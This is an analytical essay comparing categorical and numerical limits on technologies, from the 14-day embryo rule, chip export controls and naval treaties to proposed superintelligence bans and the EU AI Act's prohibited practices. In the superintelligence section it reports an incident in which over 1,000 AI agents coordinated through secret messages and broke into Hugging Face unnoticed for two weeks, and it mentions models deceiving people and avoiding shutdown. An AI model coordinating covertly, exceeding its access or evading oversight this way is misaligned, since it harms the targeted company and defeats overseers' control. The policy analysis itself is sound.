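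At around 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. An embryo rarely splits into twins after this, so some people regard the streak as the start of an individual. British law forbids keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared, which counts as having happened by the end of the fourteenth day. Warnock wanted a number because anyone can count days, whereas scientists might argue over what they saw under a microscope.

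For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Their compliance in those years is therefore weak evidence of restraint. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped to stay within the limit. Their decision to stop is much better evidence, although it came when the limit was only beginning to restrict research.

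Pressure to raise the 14-day limit on human embryo research soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden research and recommended public discussion and review of individual projects. The Dutch health council proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure in 2024. Supporters argue that many miscarriages and birth defects begin between the second and fourth weeks of development, a period from which scientists have very little tissue to study. For stages after 28 days, they can use tissue donated after abortions.

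This is a good medical argument, but it would have been equally good in 1990. Since then, scientists have become able to do the work. People who accepted the limit as a moral boundary can reasonably ask whether a 28-day limit will last any longer once researchers can reach that too.

Embryo models fall outside a limit counted from fertilisation, because scientists make them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported models that resembled a 14-day human embryo after only about eight days of growth. Even a limit counted from the first day of growth would therefore allow the models to develop much further than an embryo could in the same time.

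Regulators have differed on whether embryo models legally count as embryos. Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one kind does. Britain has generally treated the models as outside its law, and in 2024 British scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code that asks a committee to review each project rather than setting a single limit in days.

### Repairs and what they cost

Measuring several things can make a limit harder to evade, depending on whether a product is restricted for exceeding any one of the numbers or only for exceeding all of them. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both its limits, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing the link between chips. The Washington treaty barred cruisers from exceeding either of its limits, so no navy could fit bigger guns by building a smaller ship.

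A rule that any one of several measurements can trigger will also cover more harmless products. When the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to such a rule in 2023, it had to add an exemption to avoid restricting many ordinary gaming chips. Complexity is another drawback. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that companies might give up legal sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

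A sliding scale makes a duty grow gradually, so that crossing any particular line gains little. Japan moved in this direction in 2009, when it replaced most of its 250-kilogram steps with steps of about 120. The estimated weight added to cars at nearly every threshold then fell to between 50 and 70 kilograms. (Part of this fall comes from the method, which does not allow for a car moving more than one step.)

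The United States has gone further, with a fuel-economy target that falls smoothly as a car's area grows. This removes the clusters, but Ito and Sallee point out that it rewards makers for enlarging every car a little. That enlargement is also harder to detect because the cars don't cluster in one place. In their simulation, a standard that varied with weight was still more efficient than a single standard for all cars, unless makers could trade credits. Sliding scales work better for taxes and targets than for prohibitions, since a treaty cannot easily ban a missile by degrees.

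A test of purpose can cover products that a number misses. The 2023 chip rule restricts a chip with a performance below 4,800 only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. This protects the trade in gaming chips, but makers have some control over how they describe a product. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China with a performance of about 4,700, qualified for the exemption. The 2026 rule on data centres depends on what an exporter knows about its customer, so sellers could benefit from not asking. American export law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but officials have to prove it.

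Governments can also schedule a review to reconsider a numerical limit before technology makes it useless. The Washington treaty required a new conference after eight years because of possible technical developments. The London treaty of 1930 filled the Washington treaty's largest gap by limiting the total tonnage of cruisers.

A known date has disadvantages, however. Buyers who expect a stricter limit can stockpile before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not delay its 2022 rule by six months partly because a delay would have let Chinese companies stock up on equipment and parts. A review also gives a dissatisfied party a chance to demand a higher limit or leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. At the next naval conference, a year later, it asked for a fleet as large as Britain's and America's, and it walked out in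 January 1936 when they refused.

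## Do clear categories hold better than numbers?

Any number in a treaty leaves people asking why it is not a little higher. Nobody asks that about a ban on a whole category of weapon, such as poison gas, and this is a large part of the appeal of categorical limits. The argument for them has four steps:

1. Rivals can keep to a limit only if each expects the other to recognise it.
2. People recognise a difference of kind more easily than a point on a scale.
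3. If a line has no special standing, someone will take a small step past it, and then another.
4. Limits on categories therefore last longer than limits on numbers.

### Why "no gas" is simpler than "some gas"

The argument comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. Schelling wanted to know how enemies who can barely talk keep a war limited. Each side will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same, and each knows that the other is guessing too. They can stop guessing if one stopping place, which game theorists call a focal point, stands out to both of them.

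Poison gas was one of Schelling's main examples. The great powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use it against each other on the battlefield. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where, against whom and with what warning. Some versions might have been fairer than a total ban, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind, while both could understand "no gas" without explanation.

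In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling makes the same point about nuclear weapons in the Korean War. If an army may use ten, he argues, it is hard to say why it may not use eleven, or a hundred. He admits that a small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than an equal weight of ordinary explosive, but says everybody knows the difference between them. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

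The worry about small steps comes from Schelling's account of bargaining. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can plausibly retreat to 50% and stop there, but if he retreats to 49%, he looks as if he will keep conceding. Likewise, both armies can expect retreating troops to make a stand at a river, but not in an open field.

Lawyers draw a similar-sounding contrast between rules and standards. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains it as a matter of timing in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of that to whoever judges the act afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Rules are easier to predict and apply, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct.

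The contrast between rules and standards does not favour categories over numbers. A speed limit is a number, and it is about as clear as a rule can be. A ban on all gas is also a rule, but the ban on biological weapons is a standard, because it depends on whether a state has a peaceful justification for what it holds. Anyone who prefers rules for their clarity has as much reason to like the 150-kiloton test limit as the ban on gas.

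### Recognising the line and recognising a breach

Schelling's reasoning is most convincing when rivals cannot negotiate. He thought focal points also influence open negotiations, though less strongly. He notes that diplomats with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, in any shape. Treaty negotiators can write definitions, exchange data and set up a commission for disputes, so they can agree on a line that neither side would have guessed.

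The historical record fits this fairly well. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, countries have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on several very complicated missile treaties, but they had the advantages of being at peace and of needing only two countries to agree.

Numbers can also be focal points, as Schelling himself says. The 38th parallel, where the Korean War threatened to settle into stalemate, is invisible on the ground but marked on maps. He also noticed that long negotiations over elaborate formulas often end in something crude. After considering many schemes for funding a relief agency in the 1940s, governments settled on a flat 1% of each country's national product. An agreement can give even an arbitrary number some authority. Once Nixon and Brezhnev had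 agreed on 150 kilotons, both countries' weapon designers had to plan around that figure.

Categories are often less simple than they sound. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, exempts those with fewer than ten bombs if each weighs more than four kilograms, picks out a single target and meets certain other conditions. According to CNAS, a think tank, Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. CNAS suggests that the drafters wanted the moral force of a total ban and so put the exceptions in the definition. Similarly, an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets covered only projectiles under 400 grams.

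Even the ban on gas once had a gap of this kind. An 1899 declaration forbade projectiles that spread gas. In 1915, German troops attacked at Ypres with chlorine released from canisters, a method Lamberth and Scharre call technically allowable.

Breaches of a clear limit can still be hard to detect. Schelling's examples mostly concern weapons used in war, where the victims learn of a breach at once. The Soviet germ weapons programme crossed an equally clear line, but in secret laboratories. Under the 150-kiloton limit, both governments knew exactly where the line was but argued for years about whether tests had exceeded it. Schelling's argument therefore supports a categorical ban on using a weapon much better than it supports a ban on developing one.

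The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this difficulty in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to get close to detect a violation. If the technology is also part of many other activities, a close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. They compared modern weapons technologies and found that agreements are hardest to reach when both problems occur together. Clear wording solves neither problem, as the Soviet germ programme showed.

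### Small steps and sudden breaks

*Credible Commitments*, a University of California text on strategy, describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. The interwar limit on cruisers eroded in roughly this way. Italy and Japan went somewhat over the limit, Britain let the Italian excess pass, and Germany went much further.

Most of the other numerical limits did not loosen gradually like this. The 150-kiloton limit has stayed the same since 1974, despite the allowance for slight breaches. Britain's limit on embryo research has been 14 days since 1990, and the people who want to change it are asking for 28 days rather than a small extension. South Korea's missile limit rose, but in large, open steps that Washington had accepted. Limits based on categories can also loosen gradually. American health officials several times relaxed their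 rules on recombinant DNA, which were mostly based on kinds of experiment.

A categorical limit can also fail more completely than a number. Schelling warned that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might destroy the restraint for every later war, because nobody would again believe so firmly that nuclear weapons were different. The restraint on bombing cities collapsed in a similar way in the Second World War. Germany and Britain held back early on, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. By contrast, a nuclear test that accidentally reached 160 kilotons, just over the 150-kiloton treaty limit, would probably have led only to a diplomatic inquiry.

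Governments can strengthen or weaken a category by how they behave. Schelling thought that talks about a nuclear test ban would reinforce the belief that nuclear weapons were special. He also pointed out that widespread use of nuclear explosives for digging would help weaken that belief. The American and Soviet programmes of peaceful explosions might have done so if they had grown much larger.

### Weapons that states can do without

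Categorical bans may last because states mostly accept them for weapons they do not value much, which has little to do with clarity. CNAS considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrain it. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but the countries that have them think they are uniquely useful, and only chemical weapons are subject to a ban that nearly every country has joined.

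Gas does have military uses, so its low value only partly explains the restraint. The threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

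The use of poison gas shows that a clear limit is not always enough. Nazi Germany killed huge numbers of people with gas but never used it against a power that could reply in kind. The Syrian government used it on its own people. "No gas" was an equally clear rule in all these cases, but it did not protect people who could not retaliate.

Countries may also refuse a broad ban on a weapon they want. Proposals to abolish submarines failed at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, joined when they felt safe but left between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban was as clear as before, but they had come to want the mines. A comparison of bans in force misses most of the refusals, so it makes broad bans look more achievable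 than they are.

### Historical comparisons

CNAS's review of arms control covers 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. A limit counts as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. The review concludes that restraint depends on whether states want it, given a weapon's military value and its horror, and on whether it is feasible. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can comply with it, whether others can check that they do, and how many countries have to agree.

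The table below gives a rough comparison based on the review's own labels. "Bans" includes three unwritten norms against weapons, and "partial limits" are those the review describes as limiting, regulating or restricting something. The table omits three ancient bans whose results are unknown.

| Type of limit | Attempts | Successful or mostly so | Mixed or some success | Failed, lapsed or overtaken |
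|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 30 | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| Partial limits | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The difference is striking, but it depends heavily on how CNAS grouped the cases. CNAS counts five American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements on nuclear arsenals as one success. Counting them separately would raise the number of successful partial limits from two in eleven to six in fifteen. CNAS classes the INF Treaty as a ban, although the treaty defined the banned missiles by a numerical range. Four of the successful bans concern Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and outer space, where few states had much reason to put the forbidden weapons. The same researchers chose the cases, judged the outcomes and proposed the explanation, so a second team might well have scored some cases differently.

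Landmines offer a closer comparison because the weapon stays the same. CNAS rates a 1980 protocol that regulated their use as unsuccessful and the 1997 ban as generally successful. The ban led countries to remove or destroy more than 53 million mines. But *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, uses the stricter version of the protocol that states agreed in 1996 to argue that regulation would probably control autonomous weapons better than an outright ban. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the 1996 protocol, which supports this view. The ban had more effect on the countries that joined it, but countries with some of the largest stocks of mines did not join.

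Two legal scholars had earlier looked for traits that make a weapon easier to restrain. According to CNAS, Sean Watts identified six: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, how disruptive it is, and its notoriety. None of the six concerns the wording of the rule. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors that help a ban succeed, including a clear and narrow prohibition. Both scholars treat the weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the most important factor.

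Crootof's emphasis on narrowness counts against banning a whole field. In Lawfare, she combines her findings with those of Watts and adds that a ban is more likely to succeed if armies have other means to a similar end. The ban on blinding lasers meets both conditions because it forbids one purpose, blinding, and still lets armies use lasers to dazzle. Lamberth and Scharre note that it does not mention a laser's power, so the negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop. This is a good reason to define limits on weapons that do not exist yet by purpose rather than by a number.

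None of these studies can separate the effect of clarity from the effects of other factors. Eight factors that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and even the CNAS study covers only 44 cases. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, a weapon that few armies want is easier to ban completely, and a complete ban is easier to state clearly.

Maas has the largest collection, a list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, but cautions that many need much more analysis. The shorter survey in Verfassungsblog reports that governments at least considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. It also mentions a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed and nobody built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

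Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt machines leave few traces and people easily assume they would never have worked. This is a fair warning, but it is also possible to mistake a technology's shortcomings for restraint. The survey attributes the early decline of electric cars to a taste for touring and a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of the batteries is at least as good an explanation. The survey's cases are good evidence that restraint happens. They don't much help to show whether clear categories hold better than numbers, since many of these projects ended because of cost, risk or politics, without any agreed limit.

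### Fifteen limits compared

The next table scores fifteen limits on whether parties complied, whether the limit lasted, whether it bounded the harm its makers feared, and whether it avoided harmful substitution. "Yes" is the good result in every column. The scores are judgements, and some are close. The table omits mirror life because nobody can make it yet.

| Limit | Complied | Lasted | Bounded the harm | Avoided substitution |
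|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole field** | | | | |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 halt and 1976 guidelines | Mostly | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Nuclear power in four European countries | Yes | In three | Partly | No |
| Nuclear tests in air, space and water, 1963 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| All nuclear tests, 1996 | Mostly; disputed | Yes, though never in force | Partly | Partly |
| **One application** | | | | |
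| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile changes to the environment | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Heritable gene editing | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| **Numerical** | | | | |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Missile exports, 300 km and 500 kg | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
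| South Korean missiles | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| INF range band | No | No | Partly | No |
| Interwar warship limits | No | No | Partly | No |
| 14-day embryo limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

All five limits on applications have lasted, compared with two of the six numerical limits. If the type of limit made no difference, there would be about a one in 22 chance that all five were among the seven limits that lasted. But this figure depends heavily on how the missile export guideline is classified. The guideline still has its original numbers, and it is listed as not having lasted only because the United States has reinterpreted it. Counting it as having lasted raises the chance to about one in eight.

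The cases were also not drawn at random, which is a bigger problem than chance. They are well documented, most involve the same few powerful countries, and several are famous because something went wrong. The two groups also differ in how much people wanted what they were giving up. Few armies needed blinding lasers, but the INF Treaty and the warship limits covered weapons that governments were already building. The 14-day limit is numerical, and it lasted for decades while hardly anyone could reach it. Belgium's ban on new nuclear plants was categorical, and parliament repealed it when the country wanted the electricity. In both cases, demand explains the result better than the type of limit does.

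The results for substitution are more convincing because we can see how it happens in each case. A numerical limit always permits something just on the other side of it, and makers build that. Some categorical limits also led to substitution. The 1963 ban drove nuclear testing underground, and Austria replaced its unused reactor with coal. The bans on chemical and biological weapons did better because they forbid pursuing a purpose by almost any means, which leaves little to switch to. Their weakness is that outsiders find it hard to detect a purpose, as the first column shows for biological weapons.

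These cases are too few to show how often each type of limit succeeds, but they can disprove sweeping claims. The embryo limit shows that people do not always push past an arbitrary number, and the Soviet germ programme shows that a clear category does not enforce itself.

The nuclear test treaties come closest to a fair comparison, since largely the same countries limited the same activity in three ways. Moving from the 150-kiloton limit to a total ban ended arguments about how large a permitted test had been, but each country still needed a way to check whether the others were testing.

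## Banning superintelligence

The world had already seen hundreds of nuclear explosions when negotiators set the limit on nuclear tests at zero, but the people who want to ban superintelligence say that no one has built it yet. Lawmakers therefore have to describe it in advance, clearly enough for a court to recognise it. The best-known attempts describe quite different things.

### Three definitions

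The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in", as quoted in a draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026).

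In September 2026 Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed an American law that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, gives two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. The performance test covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The disempowerment test covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

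The performance test seems to have narrowed before the two lawmakers introduced the bill on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text covers a system that beats humans in *most* domains or tasks, so it would no longer cover one that only matches them.

ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, drafted the British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft does not specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four or only one. The definition does not compare AI with people's abilities.

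| Text | AI it would prohibit | Point of comparison | Can the ban end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (October 2025) | Far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Yes, with scientific consensus and public support |
| US summary (September 3, 2026) | As good as people at a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | "Human" performance, not further defined | No |
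| US bill (September 23, 2026) | Better than people at most tasks, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | "Human" performance | No |
| UK draft (2026) | Able to damage national security by overcoming the authorities | The British state | No end date |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British one in September as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want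 a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Would a current model be illegal?

Whether the performance test makes a model illegal depends on which humans the model is compared with. Suppose a model attempts 100 cognitive tasks and beats the average adult at 85 of them, a trained professional at 45, and the best person in the world at 10. If "most" means more than half, the model is illegal only if the standard is the average adult.

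Whether a model is legal also depends on how the examiners count tasks. Suppose that 20 of the tasks at which the professional did better were long projects of various kinds, and the examiners decide to count them as only four. The model now beats the professional at 45 tasks out of 84, or 54%, so it becomes illegal even though it hasn't changed.

Today's best models probably meet the test as worded in the September 3 summary, because they match or beat ordinary people at programming, mathematics, translation and many other kinds of mental work. Whether they meet the test in the introduced version is harder to judge. The blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) argues that nothing on the market qualifies, since the best models still fail at tasks that a competent intern can handle. But a system can fail at some easy tasks and still beat people at most others. No current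 model meets the Statement's definition, which requires outperforming everyone at nearly everything.

The disempowerment test is closer to the harm that people fear, but nobody can run it. Only the disaster itself would be conclusive, so examiners would have to test parts of the ability, such as hacking, deception and avoiding shutdown, and then guess whether together they amount to the whole. AI systems already have some of these abilities. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got access to the internet, coordinated through secret messages and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Breaking into a company is far from overpowering humanity but closer to "undermining" a government, and a model that could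 shut down a power grid and evade the police might meet the British definition without being especially intelligent in other ways.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted the American bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This part of the bill best supports the complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Current models do sometimes deceive people. However, the sponsors' summary says that the government would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep such a model if it could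 fix it, though nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a tendency to deceive.

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the American ban. Companies would have to send it their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. In Britain the Home Secretary would set the detailed rules, and criminal courts would decide whether someone had broken the law. Neither country has a recognised test for superintelligence that these officials could adopt.

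### The case for a ban

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Sanders makes the case without technical language, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. This simplicity is politically useful because voters can understand a rule against building machines that nobody can control, while few could say whether a given amount of computation is too much. The Statement's signers also range from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and such a varied group would be unlikely to agree on a detailed regulation.

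Supporters also say that a ban would leave ordinary AI alone. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary AI alone if officials read it narrowly. But the same bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Leading models passed that level in 2023, so anyone who wants only superintelligence banned would have to accept a pause on most frontier development as well.

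Unlike the ceiling on nuclear tests and the limits on chip exports, the definitions contain no number that companies could treat as a permitted maximum and build up to. The threat of prison is meant to keep people well away from what is banned. Violators could face up to life in prison in Britain and up to 20 years in the United States, where a court could also dissolve a company. The American sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

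The sponsors add that AI companies have already accepted the principle. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing systems they could not make safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. With a law in place, companies could no longer use the excuse that stopping would mean losing to domestic competitors. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Their support counts for a little more than that of professional campaigners, since the bill would restrict their own employers.

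### Objections and replies

Ganglani warns that a broad definition would outlaw ordinary research, while a narrow one would catch nothing until it was too late. In response, ControlAI would punish recklessness as well as intent. Under its draft, a developer commits a crime by creating a substantial risk of superintelligence in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. Laws against dangerous driving work similarly, without a precise definition of danger. A developer who is unsure can also stay further from the line, which is what supporters want. This is a fair reply as long as experts roughly agree on how far away the line is. They currently disagree a great deal, so a jury could hear respected scientists on both sides.

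Even with a better definition, nobody might notice when a developer passed the banned threshold. A nuclear test happens at a particular moment, but a model's abilities grow during training, and its makers discover many of them only later, when they test it or give it new tools. Supporters of a ban would therefore let officials act early. ControlAI's draft would allow the Home Secretary to halt work for up to six months at a time if a dangerous skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Inspectors could test a system without letting the company watch, so that the company could not train its next model to pass the test. These powers would help, but someone would still have to judge whether a skill was approaching the dangerous level.

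A more basic problem is that every step towards superintelligence may be a legal product. The dispute over mirror life raised the same difficulty, and Oehm's answer there was to put the line some distance before the danger. ControlAI does this too. Its draft requires the Home Secretary to list four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money or other financial resources
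- developing dangerous technology, including weapons

The skills count only if the AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction. The main offence would include deliberately making a "material improvement" in any one of them, even if the resulting model was nowhere near superintelligent. In practice, the ban would therefore mostly prohibit making AI better at these four skills.

That brings back some of the problems a clear category was supposed to avoid. An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase, so a company could make a series of improvements, each too small to count. The ban would also apply to ordinary AI, because a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it. The draft also requires the Home Secretary to regulate such related abilities in proportion to the risk.

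The draft would also forbid developing AI that does AI research with "material autonomy", because many people most fear AI systems designing their successors. But an AI does not meet that definition if a person approves its goals and methods before each important stage. Token human involvement does not count when officials judge the four skills, but the draft has no such rule for research. A company could probably comply by having an engineer approve each plan with a click.

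The last common objection is that rivals will not join. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. A country that stopped alone might lose the race. Sobel replies in PoliticsHome that no country could win it, because a superintelligence built with today's methods would obey nobody and endanger the country that built it. If governments came to believe this, each would have a reason to stop even if the others did not. But a government that thinks it can control the system, or that a rival might be able to, still has a reason to build it first.

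Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international ban. The American bill matters more, since it would bind most of the leading companies. The British draft covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom or someone directs it from there, so a company could avoid it by moving both its computers and its managers abroad.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports preparing to slow AI down but doubts that rivals could easily check on each other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that governments can track large collections of chips much more easily than research on better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power not covered by the agreement becomes more dangerous. Lifting a ban would also be difficult. An international body that approved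 further progress might need to see the participants' most valuable secrets, and the Statement requires scientific consensus without specifying who would decide that scientists had reached it.

### Why the ban needs a measurable trigger

An official enforcing a ban must be able to stop a particular project on a particular day and defend the decision in court. The company needs to know beforehand what would trigger enforcement, and a foreign government needs evidence it can check without trusting either of them. "Better than humans at most tasks" is too vague for these purposes, which is why both bills rely on measurements further down. The American bill bases its pause on the number of training operations. The British draft requires large suppliers of computing power to record who uses it and how much. It also lets the Home Secretary set thresholds for the four skills, though a court could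 treat a result above a threshold only as evidence.

The lists in the chemical weapons treaty support its wider ban in a similar way. A numerical threshold that supports a wider ban does less damage when it is wrong, because falling below it doesn't make the forbidden thing legal. The treaty can also work after a breach, since investigators can take samples from a victim and identify the poison. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can't rely on acting after a breach, because they believe the first serious one might leave nobody able to respond.

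A ban on superintelligence has to take effect well before systems become dangerous, so it will also stop many harmless ones. The trigger could be a measured ability, as in the limits OpenAI has proposed, or an amount of training compute, as in several draft treaties. Either would need regular revision, because a threshold that leaves a wide margin today could leave very little once developers can build the same abilities with less computing power or combine several permitted models into a more capable system.

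## Banning particular uses of AI

Lawmakers can ban particular uses of AI without defining superintelligence, because such bans apply however capable the system is. The European Union has done this since February 2, 2025, when Article 5 of its AI Act began to apply. Like the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the article forbids certain purposes and leaves the technology itself mostly unrestricted.

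The European Commission originally proposed four kinds of prohibition. The final law has more, as the academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes. *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists eight, nearly all of which have a condition or an exception.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
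| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to certain kinds of bad treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases from scraped images | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
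| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Police may sort some lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Legal for three purposes |

### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring applies when three things are true:

1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time.
2. It bases the result on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
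3. The score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or that happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

The third condition separates legal scores from illegal ones, so there is no separate list of exceptions. Suppose an insurer tracks how its customers drive and charges fast drivers more. The data and the penalty both concern driving, so the score is legal if the increase fits the risk. A city that used the same score to move people down the waiting list for public housing would break the law.

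A court can fairly easily tell whether someone used a score in an unrelated setting by comparing that setting with the one the data came from. Proportionality is harder to judge. The original proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities, but the final ban also covers companies.

People harmed by a score may not know that it exists. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring system. The system's role took years to become public, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

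### Live facial recognition by police

The last ban in the table concerns "real-time remote biometric identification". This usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database, without their taking part. "Real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot escape the rule by waiting a minute. Police may use such a system only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

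- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a serious crime

The third purpose covers only crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned and also appear in an annex to the Act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The annex lists 16 kinds of offence, including murder, rape and terrorism. Requiring both makes the limit harder to get around, because a national parliament could raise the maximum sentence for shoplifting to four years but couldn't add shoplifting to the annex.

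Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. Police must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may look only for specific people, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on the match alone.

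The ban forbids using these systems but not selling them, and it applies only to law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead. Police may still search recorded footage afterwards, under looser conditions.

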